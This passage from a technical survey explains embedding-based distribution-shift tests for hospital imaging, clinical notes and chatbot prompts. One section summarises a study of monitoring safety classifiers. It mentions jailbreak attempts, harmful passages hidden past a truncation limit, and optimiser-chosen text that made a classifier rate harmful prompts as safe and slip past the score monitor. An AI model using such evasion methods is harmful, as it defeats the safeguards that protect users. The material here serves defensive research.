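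Generated images may imitate shifts that have never occurred at the hospital better than simple alterations do. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* used images generated to imitate another scanner. Changes in a classifier's performance on these images correlated at 0.93 with the changes on real images, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration, a change in sharpness. But a shift test might respond to traces left by the image generator and so appear more powerful than it is. The hospital can check for this by generating images that imitate the original scanner and testing whether they raise alarms too.

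Two hundred repetitions give only rough figures. If the actual false alarm rate is 5%, the measured rate will usually fall between 2% and 8%. At detection rates near 85%, two encoders tested on separate windows must differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Using the same windows for both makes the comparison more precise. If one candidate raises more false alarms than another, the hospital should adjust the cut-offs until the rates match, since a test that raises alarms more often will also detect more shifts.

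Shortcuts for choosing an encoder are risky. In the blood-cell audit, the encoder with the best home score had a macro-F1 on MLL23 that was 0.15 below the best encoder's. Another method rated encoders without labels, by how evenly their predictions were spread over the cell types. It picked the best encoder when the types were equally common, but its picks fell 0.25 to 0.37 short of the best when the mix was unequal.

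The final choice depends on which shifts the hospital needs the test to detect. Suppose that encoder A detects a past software change in 95% of windows and a fall in the share of women in 50%, while encoder B detects each in 80%. If the hospital already tracks its patients' sex from their records, A is the better choice despite its lower average. If neither encoder detected the software change reliably, the hospital could use larger windows, which would delay the alarm, or add an image statistic that responds to that change.

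## Detecting shift in text with language encoders

A hospital can test clinical notes for shift with the same MMD permutation test it uses for X-rays. But an encoder accepts only a limited amount of text, so the test may not cover all of a long note.

### From a note to one vector

The encoder first splits a note into tokens from a fixed list. A common word such as "lungs" is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word breaks into several. Each token gets a starting vector, which passes through a stack of layers and picks up information from the tokens around it. The output is one vector per token.

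To pool the token vectors into a single vector, the hospital can average them, use the vector of a special token at the start of the text, or use the last token's vector. The last token is a common choice for models that generate text, such as GPT-2. In these models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole note. Using it can also make the embedding sensitive to how notes end, for example if a software update adds the same electronic signature to all of them.

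Encoders also have a maximum input length, which is 512 tokens for the widely used BERT, and software often drops any text past the limit without a warning. This is a particular problem for radiology reports, which usually end with the radiologist's conclusion.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested shift detection for classifiers that flag harmful requests to chatbots. One set of test prompts hid harmful passages in harmless texts of 2,152 to 6,098 characters, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters to the classifiers. In 200 of the 300 prompts, this cut off the entire harmful passage. The shift monitor still raised alarms because the harmless text differed from the reference prompts. Leong acknowledges that the experiment therefore measured detection of the surrounding text.

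A hospital can avoid truncation by cutting long notes into pieces, embedding each piece and averaging the results. If it tests the pieces separately, it has to shuffle whole notes in the permutation test, for the same reason that it keeps the four images of a mammogram together.

Cleaning the text can also hide a shift. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) presents an IBM tool for detecting drift in text. The tool deletes emojis, web addresses and HTML tags before embedding, so it could not detect a sudden rise in messages with links unless the wording changed too.

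### Sentence encoders and language models

A *sentence encoder* learns to give texts with related meanings similar embeddings. It trains on pairs such as a question and its answer, or two versions of the same sentence. As with SimCLR's altered copies, training discourages the encoder from recording whatever differs within a pair, such as wording or length. Some multilingual encoders train on translations, so their embeddings should change little when the language changes.

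Style, layout and language all help a language model predict words, so training encourages its inner layers to retain information about them. Its embeddings should therefore reveal changes in how people write better than a sentence encoder's, which should be better at revealing changes in what people write about. This expectation is based only on how the models are trained, and similar expectations about image encoders held only in part. Seldon's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews*, a tutorial for a drift-detection library, does warn, however, that the embedding significantly affects the type of drift a test detects.

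Madaan and colleagues compared the two approaches on single texts. One version of their tool averaged BERT's token vectors, and the other used a small sentence encoder. Each version classified texts as coming from the training collection or a different one, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. With insurance reviews as the training collection and film reviews as the other, the BERT version scored 50.3% and the sentence encoder 98.6%. But the BERT version scored slightly or moderately higher on six of the ten pairs of collections. The two versions also used different models to score the embeddings, so BERT may not be the cause of the failure on film reviews.

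### Which properties of a text affect the distance

Research on text generators offers more direct evidence. Pillutla and colleagues introduced a text counterpart of the Fréchet Inception Distance in *MAUVE* (2021). Their measure, also called MAUVE, works as follows:

1. The program embeds human-written and generated texts with a language model.
2. It sorts all the embeddings into clusters, typically several hundred.
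3. It computes the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. Call these shares $P$ and $Q$.
4. It compares $P$ and $Q$ with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the collections are similar.

The comparison in step 4 uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$, which is zero if the shares are equal and grows as they diverge.

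Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, show what clustering discards. If $p$ and $q$ are the full distributions of the texts and $c$ is the cluster, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_c)+\text{the average divergence within clusters}$$

The last term is never negative, so the divergence between cluster shares can't exceed the divergence between the texts. If doctors rewrote all their notes but every note stayed in its old cluster, the score would not change.

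Despite this loss, distances based on clusters agreed with human judgements of text quality better than distances based on the texts' estimated probabilities. Simpler formulas applied to the same clusters did about as well as MAUVE's formula. This resembles the finding for image generators, where the choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of distance.

Pimentel and colleagues then tested which properties of the texts the clusters reflect. With many clusters, they could predict from a review's cluster whether it was positive or negative, even when they formed the clusters from general web pages. They could predict topic and author with reasonable accuracy only when they formed the clusters from texts that differed in topic or author. The embeddings therefore contained this information, but clusters formed from other data lost it. A hospital that computes its principal components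 only from old notes could lose information about a new topic in the same way.

In another experiment, they took 5,000 human-written web texts, kept half as the reference and altered the other half. They embedded each text with GPT-2 XL, using the last word's vector.

| Alteration | Effect on the distance |
|---|---|
| Removing "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
| Cutting each text to a third of its length | Larger than for removing articles |
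| Exchanging the first halves of texts at random | Clear increase |
| Removing all common function words, such as "that" and "so" | Very large increase |
| Shuffling all the words | Very large increase |

The embeddings therefore reflect a text's word order and coherence as well as its vocabulary. The effect of shortening texts is harder to interpret because it also changes their last words, so the distance may partly reflect how the shortened texts end.

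These results suggest that a new reporting style could trigger a shift alarm on radiology reports even if the findings stay the same. For example, radiologists drop many function words when they switch from full sentences to fragments like "No effusion. Heart size normal."

The alterations did not cover negation, numbers or spelling, and all the texts were in English. An encoder could give similar embeddings to "no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax", or to doses of 5 mg and 50 mg, because each pair shares a topic and differs by only one word. Misspellings may be easier to detect because they change the tokens. A hospital can check its own encoder with the same half-and-half test as for images, for example by multiplying every dose by ten in half of its old notes.

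### The same header on every note

Suppose the hospital introduces a new template that puts the same header at the top of every note. The header contains the hospital's name, a privacy notice and a list of section titles. The patients and their diagnoses stay the same.

Let each note have 240 tokens and the header 60, and let the hospital average the token vectors. Write $m$ for the average over a note's own tokens and $c$ for the average over the header's. If the header leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged, the new embedding is

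$$m'=\frac{240\,m+60\,c}{300}=0.8\,m+0.2\,c$$

Every note moves a fifth of the way towards the same point $c$. If $\mu$ is the old average embedding, the new average is $\mu+0.2(c-\mu)$. The notes also move closer together, since the differences between them shrink by 20%. (In a real encoder, the header would also slightly change the vectors of the other tokens.)

Suppose that $c$ lies 5 standard deviations from $\mu$, where the standard deviation is that of the old notes in that direction. The average then moves by one standard deviation. By the earlier formula, adjusted for the smaller spread of the new notes, about 13 notes in each set give a test 80% power to detect this shift.

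A real clinical change may be much harder to detect. Suppose the share of notes about pneumonia rises from 10% to 20%, and these notes differ from the others by one standard deviation. The average then moves by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the test needs about 1,570 notes in each set to detect the change 80% of the time. With 500 notes in each set, it would miss the outbreak about two times in three but almost certainly detect the header. The header would also trigger an alarm in every later window, so staff could not tell from the alarms when an outbreak began.

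The header can push clinical content past the encoder's token limit. If the encoder reads at most 256 tokens, the header and the first 196 tokens of the note fill that limit, and the last 44 tokens are cut. In a radiology report, those tokens may contain the conclusion, so the embedding can lose clinical content that is still in the note.

The simplest remedy is to delete the header before embedding. To check whether the header explains an alarm, the hospital can add it to the reference notes and rerun the test. If the alarm persists, something else has changed too, which is likely if the new template also has drop-down menus or required fields. The hospital should also run the monitored model on the same notes with and without the header, because the header may affect its predictions.

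### Early tests on reviews and tweets

*Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings* (Feldhans et al., 2021) compared several tests on two benchmark datasets with varying amounts of drift. Kernel two-sample tests, which include MMD, and a test that estimates the squared difference between the two densities did better than separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each embedding dimension. One likely reason the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did worse is the Bonferroni correction, which lowers a cut-off of 0.05 to about 0.00007 for 768 tests. All the tests did better on smaller embeddings.

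An early study with larger language models used Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 2009 for training classifiers to recognise positive and negative messages. The training set has 1.6 million tweets that originally contained emoticons, which the collection's developers used as labels and then deleted. The test set has 359 hand-labelled tweets, which the developers found by searching for various subjects. The two sets therefore come from different populations, even though researchers had trained models on one and tested them on the other.

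In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) embedded both parts with six pretrained language models and plotted the first two principal components. The two parts separated clearly with GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, and partially with RoBERTa and Falcon 1B. They did not visibly separate with the sixth model.

Vargas and colleagues describe the method as an ad hoc qualitative measure rather than a principled test statistic, and inspecting a plot gives no false alarm rate. They also suggest that separation improves with model size, but GPT-2 separated the parts better than Falcon 1B, which is several times larger than the standard GPT-2. The plot also doesn't show whether the separation comes from the subjects of the tweets or from the way people write when they use emoticons.

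The shift had a small effect on accuracy. When Vargas and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2 on 20,000 tweets from the training part, it classified 84.1% of the test part correctly. A linear classifier on the original, frozen GPT-2 scored 86.3% after training on only 300 tweets from the test part. The same kind of classifier on the retrained GPT-2 scored 84.7%, so retraining on the emoticon tweets seems to have made the embeddings slightly worse for this task.

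### User prompts to chatbots

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured shift and its consequences on a much larger scale, using 479,000 English-language conversations between the public and OpenAI's models, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by time, region, and type of user. They classified users by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

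They fine-tuned three base models on each of the resulting 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They tested these on prompts from a later period, another region or another user group, in 192 combinations. In each test, they compared the model with one fine-tuned on data that included the new period, or came from the new region or group. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer, using 57,600 evaluation prompts in all.

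The study reports 4.68 million training prompts, but this total appears to count the same training set once for each combination that uses it. Training each of the 81 models once, with 5,000 or 10,000 prompts per set, takes about 675,000 prompts.

Seegmiller and Preum measured shift by averaging the token vectors from the language model's final layer and computing MAUVE between 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 new ones.

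| Difference between training and new prompts | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. Two equally good models would each lose nearly half of their comparisons, so the 44% loss rate for time is a modest disadvantage.

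As the time between training and testing grew, MAUVE fell and the models lost comparisons more often. The embedding distance was a useful sign of worse performance within this type of shift, but a poor guide across types. User groups differed less than time periods did, yet the models lost about twice as often across groups. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average between time periods, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

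Part of the explanation may be that a few people wrote many of the prompts. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often repeated a template with small changes. Their examples include two requests for a "vividly detailed" story from Massachusetts and two requests for scripts about college sport from Pennsylvania. If one person's prompts appear in both the training and evaluation data, the opponent has been trained on near-copies of the prompts used to evaluate it. MAUVE would also partly measure differences between individuals instead of regions. Keeping each user's prompts together when splitting the data would test this explanation.

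Language may also contribute. One of the example prompts from Paris is in French, although the study intended to include only English.

### Scores and embeddings in safety classifiers

Leong compared a test on a classifier's scores with an MMD test on its embeddings, using four safety classifiers that included Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In each run, a classifier received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. The score test computed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic on the most recent 100 or 200 scores. The MMD test used windows of 100 embeddings from the classifier's last hidden layer, not from a separate encoder.

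The score test raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counts only 86.8% as valid detections, because in the others the alarm came before the shift or the test also raised an alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The MMD test detected the shift in all 120 of its runs. On windows without a shift, its false alarm rate ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard, but each classifier had only 30 such windows, so 10% is three false alarms.

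These results don't show that the embedding test is better. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, a difference that should be easy to detect from the classifiers' scores. As Leong points out, the detection times aren't comparable. The MMD test used only windows filled entirely with shifted prompts, so it couldn't raise an alarm before the hundredth shifted prompt. The score test could raise one while its window was still mostly harmless. In 120 runs with 500 reference scores, it raised an alarm after an average of 27.5 shifted prompts.

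An embedding test might be more useful when an attack succeeds. Leong also used 22 harmful prompts with added text that an optimiser had chosen to make one classifier score them as safe. The test on that classifier's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because most of these prompts scored like harmless ones. The embeddings might still have differed, but Leong reports only the score test for these prompts.

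False alarms may be a bigger problem in everyday use. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the score test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. An embedding test probably needs the same precaution, because stories and code are likely to have very different embeddings even when both are harmless.

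## When the encoder and the monitored model disagree

An embedding test can show that new X-rays differ from old ones, but a hospital also needs to know whether its tumour classifier still works. The test can raise an alarm when the classifier is unharmed, or miss a change that makes it worse, so there are four cases, depending on whether the test raises an alarm and whether the classifier has got worse.

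| | Performance has fallen | Performance has held |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | The hospital labels some new images, finds the problem and repairs or suspends the classifier | The hospital pays for labels and finds nothing wrong |
| **No alarm** | Errors continue until the diagnoses arrive | The hospital carries on, correctly |

Most alarms can come from harmless shifts even if the test works well. Suppose that of 100 monthly windows, 5 contain a shift that harms the classifier, 25 contain a harmless shift and 70 contain none. A test with 80% power against both kinds of shift and a 5% false alarm rate raises 27 or 28 alarms, of which 4, or about one in seven, are for harmful shifts. Raising the power to 100% catches the remaining harmful shift, but it also catches more harmless ones, so the proportion hardly changes.

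It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was harmless. Kore and colleagues recorded alarms during the COVID-19 pandemic while the classifier's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, stayed stable. This suggests the alarms were harmless, but the average could hide changes in individual findings. When the researchers varied the share of patients from each of two hospital sites, the averages over all findings moved by less than 3%, while scores for some individual findings moved more.

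A labelled audit can also miss harm if its sample is out of date. In an example from the same paper, staff check 100 of an algorithm's alerts each month, 90 for men and 10 for women, to match the hospital's patients. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are wrong, or 9% overall. If the patients become 90% women and the audit keeps its old proportions, it will still show 9% although the true figure is now about 19%, so a correct alarm about the change would look false. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and differ slightly from the printed ones.)

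### An example with two axes

Suppose two numbers describe each X-ray. Axis 1 is the density of a shadow in the lung, and axis 2 is the sharpness of the image. Half the patients have a tumour. They average 1 on axis 1, and the other patients average −1. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier flags every X-ray above 0 on axis 1 and ignores axis 2. Each group's mean is one standard deviation from the threshold, so the classifier is right for $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of patients.

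Now suppose a new scanner makes every image one standard deviation sharper. By the earlier formula, 16 images in each set are enough to detect this shift with 80% power. Accuracy stays at 84% because the classifier doesn't use sharpness.

If the scanner instead makes every shadow denser by one standard deviation, the classifier catches 98% of tumours but clears only 50% of healthy patients. Its accuracy is

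$$\frac{\Phi(2)+\Phi(0)}{2}=\frac{0.977+0.5}{2}\approx0.74$$

A monitoring encoder that keeps only axis 2 misses this shift completely, because the distribution of sharpness hasn't changed. Even if the encoder keeps both axes, the harmful shift is harder to detect than the harmless one. The gap between ill and healthy patients adds to the spread on axis 1, so a test on that axis needs about 31 images in each set instead of 16.

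The denser shadows lower the classifier's accuracy but not its ability to rank patients, which it still does with an AUROC of 0.92. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 restores the accuracy to 84%. The breast-screening cut-offs that stopped working on another manufacturer's scanner had the same kind of failure.

A shift on axis 1 can also improve accuracy. Accuracy rises to 93% if the new scanner moves the two group means apart, to 1.5 and −1.5, and falls to 69% if it moves them closer together, to 0.5 and −0.5. The MMD is above zero in both cases and doesn't indicate whether accuracy rose or fell.

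*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one of the model's 48 inputs, the latest result of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The account implies that the shift hardly affected the predictions, because the model gave this input little weight. Staff could look up how much each input mattered because the inputs had names, which the numbers in an embedding usually lack.

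### Where the disagreement comes from

The sharper images in the example trigger a harmless alarm because they change a feature that affects the encoder's embeddings but not the classifier's output. General-purpose encoders are prone to such alarms because their embeddings capture so much about an image. For instance, text printed in the corner of an X-ray may affect the embedding even if the classifier crops it out.

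The opposite problem arises when the classifier relies on something that the encoder discards, such as brightness or a lesion a few pixels wide.

Differences in resolution and preprocessing can cause either problem. If the classifier standardises contrast and the monitoring encoder doesn't, a change in contrast sets off the test without affecting the classifier's predictions. Conversely, shrinking the images for the encoder can hide extra noise that harms the classifier, as in the earlier example.

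An image's size alone can cause a model to fail. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed for its own radiologists. One of them, which outlines the arteries of the head and neck on CT scans, began to fail often, producing no output. Many of the failures involved scans from new photon-counting CT machines. The algorithm couldn't process the larger images and thinner slices that these machines often produced; the new detectors themselves were not the cause. Without the algorithm's outline, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case instead of 19.

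An encoder that resized these scans first would have removed the change in image size that made the algorithm fail. It might still have raised an alarm because the new detectors produce a different contrast, but that would have suggested the wrong cause to staff. The clinic found the actual cause by comparing the recorded image sizes and slice thicknesses of successful and failed runs. It then stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

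The disagreement can also come from the labels. Suppose a new guideline reverses the diagnosis of one patient in ten, regardless of where the X-ray lies on the two axes. Accuracy falls from 84% to 77%, although no X-ray has moved on either axis. No test on the images can detect this or any other pure concept shift.

### Using the classifier's own encoder

One remedy is to test the embeddings from which the classifier computes its predictions. This rules out differences in preprocessing, and the encoder can't discard anything that the classifier uses. If the distribution of these embeddings stays the same, so does the distribution of the predictions.

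But the classifier may still ignore most of what the embeddings contain. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) found a clear example in PathGen-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. To classify a tile of tissue, PathGen-CLIP compares the tile's embedding with the embeddings of two sentences, one describing a tumour and the other normal tissue, and predicts the class whose sentence is more similar.

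The tiles came from CAMELYON17, a version of the lymph-node collection described earlier. Three hospitals that used the same type of scanner supplied the reference set of 33,560 tiles. The other two hospitals used different scanners, one from Hamamatsu and one from Philips. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 tiles from each of these two hospitals, and half the tiles showed tumour. They measured the distance from each batch to the reference set and divided it by the typical distance for batches drawn from the reference set.

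At both new hospitals, the MMD was about 25 times this baseline, but PathGen-CLIP's AUROC fell by about 0.25 on the Hamamatsu images and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 on the Philips images. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures a difference relative to how much the embeddings normally vary in that direction, was larger for the Philips images even though the model performed better on them. It was about 270 times its baseline for Philips and 130 times for Hamamatsu.

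The multiples mean little on their own because the baseline shrinks as the batches grow. The comparison between the two hospitals is more informative because their batches were the same size.

PathGen-CLIP's formula explains how the distance and the performance can diverge. Let $\hat z$ be the tile's embedding and $\hat t_1$ and $\hat t_0$ the embeddings of the tumour and normal sentences, all scaled to length one. The predicted probability of tumour is

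$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,\hat z\cdot(\hat t_1-\hat t_0)\right)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The embedding has 512 dimensions, but only its component along the single direction $\hat t_1-\hat t_0$ affects the prediction. A distance computed on the whole embedding counts changes in the other 511 dimensions too. A scanner can change the tissue's colour a great deal in those dimensions while leaving tumour and normal tiles well separated along the one that matters.

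Badea and colleagues demonstrated the same point with an exact experiment on two public chest X-ray classifiers. In each, a final layer computes the outputs $z$ from an embedding $h$ of 1,024 numbers:

$$z=Wh+b$$

Adding $\delta$ to an embedding $h$ leaves the outputs $Wh+b$ unchanged if $W\delta=0$. In both classifiers, such changes span 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions. The experimenters shifted all the embeddings along one such direction, by three different amounts in each classifier. An MMD test on 64 principal components of the embeddings raised an alarm all six times, while a test on five of the outputs never did. No output changed by more than rounding error.

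They made these shifts by editing the embeddings, and a real scanner might never produce such shifts, so they also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower resolution. The embedding test detected 97% of these shifts and the output test detected 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the embeddings lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs. The other 13% is far more than the 0.5% expected from a change in a random direction, so the alterations tended to affect the outputs more than random changes would.

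The embedding test also missed some harmful shifts. In another experiment with two smaller classifiers, Badea and colleagues moved the embeddings just far enough to raise all five outputs by a fixed amount. The two larger amounts worsened the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). The output test detected all four of these shifts (two per classifier), but the embedding test detected none, even though it used the classifiers' own embeddings. Probably a small movement in a few directions was enough to change the outputs, and normal variation in the other directions masked it.

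Raising every image's output by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of the images, so the AUROC stayed exactly the same. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would see no harm and consider the lack of an alarm correct, but one that relied on the probabilities would consider it a missed problem. In the main experiment, too, the best predictor of harm depended on how harm was measured. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted the rise in the Brier score, while MMD on the embeddings best predicted the loss of AUROC. The AUROC comparison was added to the study's plan later, so it is weaker evidence.

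The two main classifiers were also mediocre on these X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 set in advance. This matters little for the algebra but more for the detection rates, which a hospital shouldn't expect to carry over to its own classifier.

### The confidence indicator and its limits

Guan and Zhou suggest watching the classifier's confidence alongside the embeddings. Their *confidence-based degradation index*, or CDI, needs no labels. The simpler of its two versions is

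$$\mathrm{CDI}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-0.5|$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of tumour for tile $i$. The index is 0 if every prediction is 0.5 and 1 if every prediction is 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.8 contributes 0.6. The other version replaces the distance from 0.5 with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and gave similar results.

The confidence index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every Hamamatsu batch, where the AUROC also fell, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 in every Philips batch, where the AUROC rose slightly. The index therefore moved in the same direction as the AUROC at both hospitals, while the MMD was the same at both.

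The 40 batches are in effect two observations, one per hospital. The Hamamatsu hospital supplied only 34,904 tiles, so its 20 batches of 5,000 must overlap, and they all share the same scanner and stain. An indicator that moved up or down at random would match the direction of the AUROC at both hospitals one time in four.

The size of the change was also a poor guide to the harm. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate and it uses a cut-off of 0.5, its expected accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{CDI})/2$, so a fall of 0.055 in the index would mean a loss of about three percentage points in accuracy. A loss of 0.25 in AUROC usually comes with a much larger fall in accuracy. PathGen-CLIP was evidently far too confident on the new scanner, as were the blood-cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested.

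Confidence can rise as accuracy falls. In the example with two axes, suppose that the classifier outputs the correct probability of a tumour for the old scanner, which gives an index of 0.68. When the new scanner makes every shadow one standard deviation denser, accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, but the index rises to about 0.72. Many of the tumours now lie further above the threshold, and the classifier's confidence rises more on them than it falls on the healthy patients.

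The mix of patients can also change the index. In the study, every batch was half tumour tiles, which is unlikely in practice. If a classifier has an average index of 0.9 on normal tiles and 0.6 on tumour tiles, its overall index is 0.75 when there are equal numbers of each. If the share of tumour tiles falls to 10%, the index rises to 0.87, although the classifier is no better at telling the two apart.

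The formula also assumes a cut-off of 0.5. Guan and Zhou allow for other cut-offs by putting them in place of 0.5, but this works badly for the low cut-offs common in screening. With a cut-off of 0.1, a completely confident negative prediction contributes only 0.2 and a completely confident positive one 1.8, so the index would mostly measure how many predictions are positive.

### MMC+ at Massachusetts General Hospital

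Another approach is to weight each signal by how closely it has followed performance in the past. Merkow and colleagues did this in MMC+, the monitoring system whose distance measure was described earlier. Their 2024 study used 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, taken from July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months, and used the next three as the reference set and the remaining 18, which included the start of the pandemic, as the test set. A language model extracted the labels from radiologists' reports.

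Each window covered 30 days, and a new one began every day. For each window, MMC+ combined 19 distances: one for the MedImageInsight embeddings, one for the classifier's nine predictions, and 17 for recorded facts such as the scanner's model, the exposure and the patient's age. For categorical facts such as the scanner's model, MMC+ used the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the share of images in each category and still works if a scanner appears that isn't in the reference set.

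The combined score is

$$\mathrm{MMC{+}}=\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,\frac{\psi_c-\zeta_c}{\eta_c}$$

Here $\psi_c$ is the distance for component $c$. Its mean $\zeta_c$ and standard deviation $\eta_c$ come from comparing 30-day windows within the reference period with the rest of that period. The weight $\alpha_c$ is the absolute correlation between the component's distance and the classifier's AUROC over those same windows. A component with a distance three standard deviations above its mean and a weight of 0.6 adds 1.8 to the score.

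These weights don't fully solve the problem of harmless alarms. Taking the absolute value gives a component whose distance grows when the classifier improves as much weight as one whose distance grows when it gets worse, so a high score can reflect either improvement or harm.

The weights are also based on very little data. The 92-day reference period gives 63 windows, but only three fit without overlapping. With three independent pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, the correlation exceeds 0.7 in absolute value half the time. Overlapping windows add some information, though probably not enough for reliable weights. Because the reference period was uneventful, the weights could not reflect how the classifier responds to a large shift.

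The score stayed steady until mid-March 2020, just after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, and then rose quickly. It fluctuated but never returned to its old level. The embeddings, the predictions and the recorded facts all followed a similar trend, so the rise isn't evidence that the embeddings added anything to the hospital's own records.

To relate the score to performance, Merkow and colleagues defined the normal range for each finding's AUROC as within three standard deviations of its mean in the reference period. The table shows how often the AUROC stayed in this range.

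| Finding | Windows with MMC+ below 10 | Windows with MMC+ of 10 or more | Change in AUROC after March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 71% | 5% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Improved from May 2020 |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% | Rose slightly |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 100% | 89% | Moved both ways |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 100% | 100% | Fluctuated widely, as before |

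Equally high drift scores coincided with worse performance on cardiomegaly and better performance on lung opacity. Merkow and colleagues call the score a sensitive but not specific indicator of changes in performance. Its sensitivity is also limited, since performance on cardiomegaly was outside its normal range in 29% of the low-drift windows.

The evidence is again weaker than the number of windows suggests. Nearly all the low-drift windows came before the pandemic and the high-drift ones after it began, so the table is effectively a single before-and-after comparison. Any quantity that changed in March 2020 and stayed changed would have given a similar table.

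They attribute the cardiomegaly result to the direction of the X-ray beam. In a posterior–anterior image, the beam enters through the patient's back, and the heart lies close to the detector at the chest. In an anterior–posterior image, the beam enters from the front and the heart lies further from the detector, so its outline looks larger. The share of anterior–posterior images rose from less than 20% to more than 40% by mid-2020. Portable machines, which staff can take to a patient's bed, accounted for 28% of examinations in the reference period and 51% in the test period.

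A change in the mix of views alone could lower the AUROC. Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.92 within each view, but an anterior–posterior view adds two standard deviations to every patient's score. Some healthy patients with that view then score higher than ill patients with the other view. The overall AUROC is 0.87 when 20% of the images are anterior–posterior and 0.84 when 40% are.

The explanation is plausible, though Merkow and colleagues only compare the two trends over time. They date the main change in view to around June 2020, while most of the changes in performance began in mid-March. Radiologists may also be more reluctant to report an enlarged heart on an anterior–posterior image, which would change the labels. Calculating the AUROC separately for each view would help test the explanation. If the AUROC stayed constant within each view, the change in the mix of views would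 account for the decline.

They also tried resetting the reference set, using October to December 2020 as the new standard. From January 2021 the score was back in its normal range. They intend this step to follow an audit and any necessary repairs. The reset changed only the standard of comparison, and the classifier was still worse at detecting cardiomegaly than in 2019. A hospital that reset its reference set without repairing the classifier would stop the alarm but not the harm to patients.

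### Hospital monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports from hospitals contain more information about running such systems than about whether their alarms indicate harm. The report closest to an embedding test is *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026). They installed a monitoring service at two British hospital trusts and ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI products to simulate live use. The service used RAD-DINO as its monitoring encoder, reduced the embeddings to 27 principal components, and flagged images that lay unusually far from the average.

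At the first trust, it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. Most of these had a visible problem, such as a badly positioned patient, an implant or an artefact. Flagging them is useful for quality control, but the number flagged can't show whether the data shifted, because Luis and colleagues set the threshold from the same 898 X-rays, at a level that a little under 10% of them would exceed regardless of their content. They also didn't measure the products' accuracy, so we can't tell which flagged images were harmful. The data for the second trust were lost because the service deleted its records after 30 days.

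At one trust, human readers accepted the AI's findings more often over the course of ten sessions. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. A hospital that uses staff agreement in place of correct labels could therefore see apparent performance improve while errors went unnoticed.

Other hospitals are collecting the records that such comparisons need. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that stores the inputs, outputs, time and model version of every prediction, along with the clinician's response. A new model first runs on real patients without showing clinicians its results. With these records, a hospital could check later which input alarms coincided with more errors.

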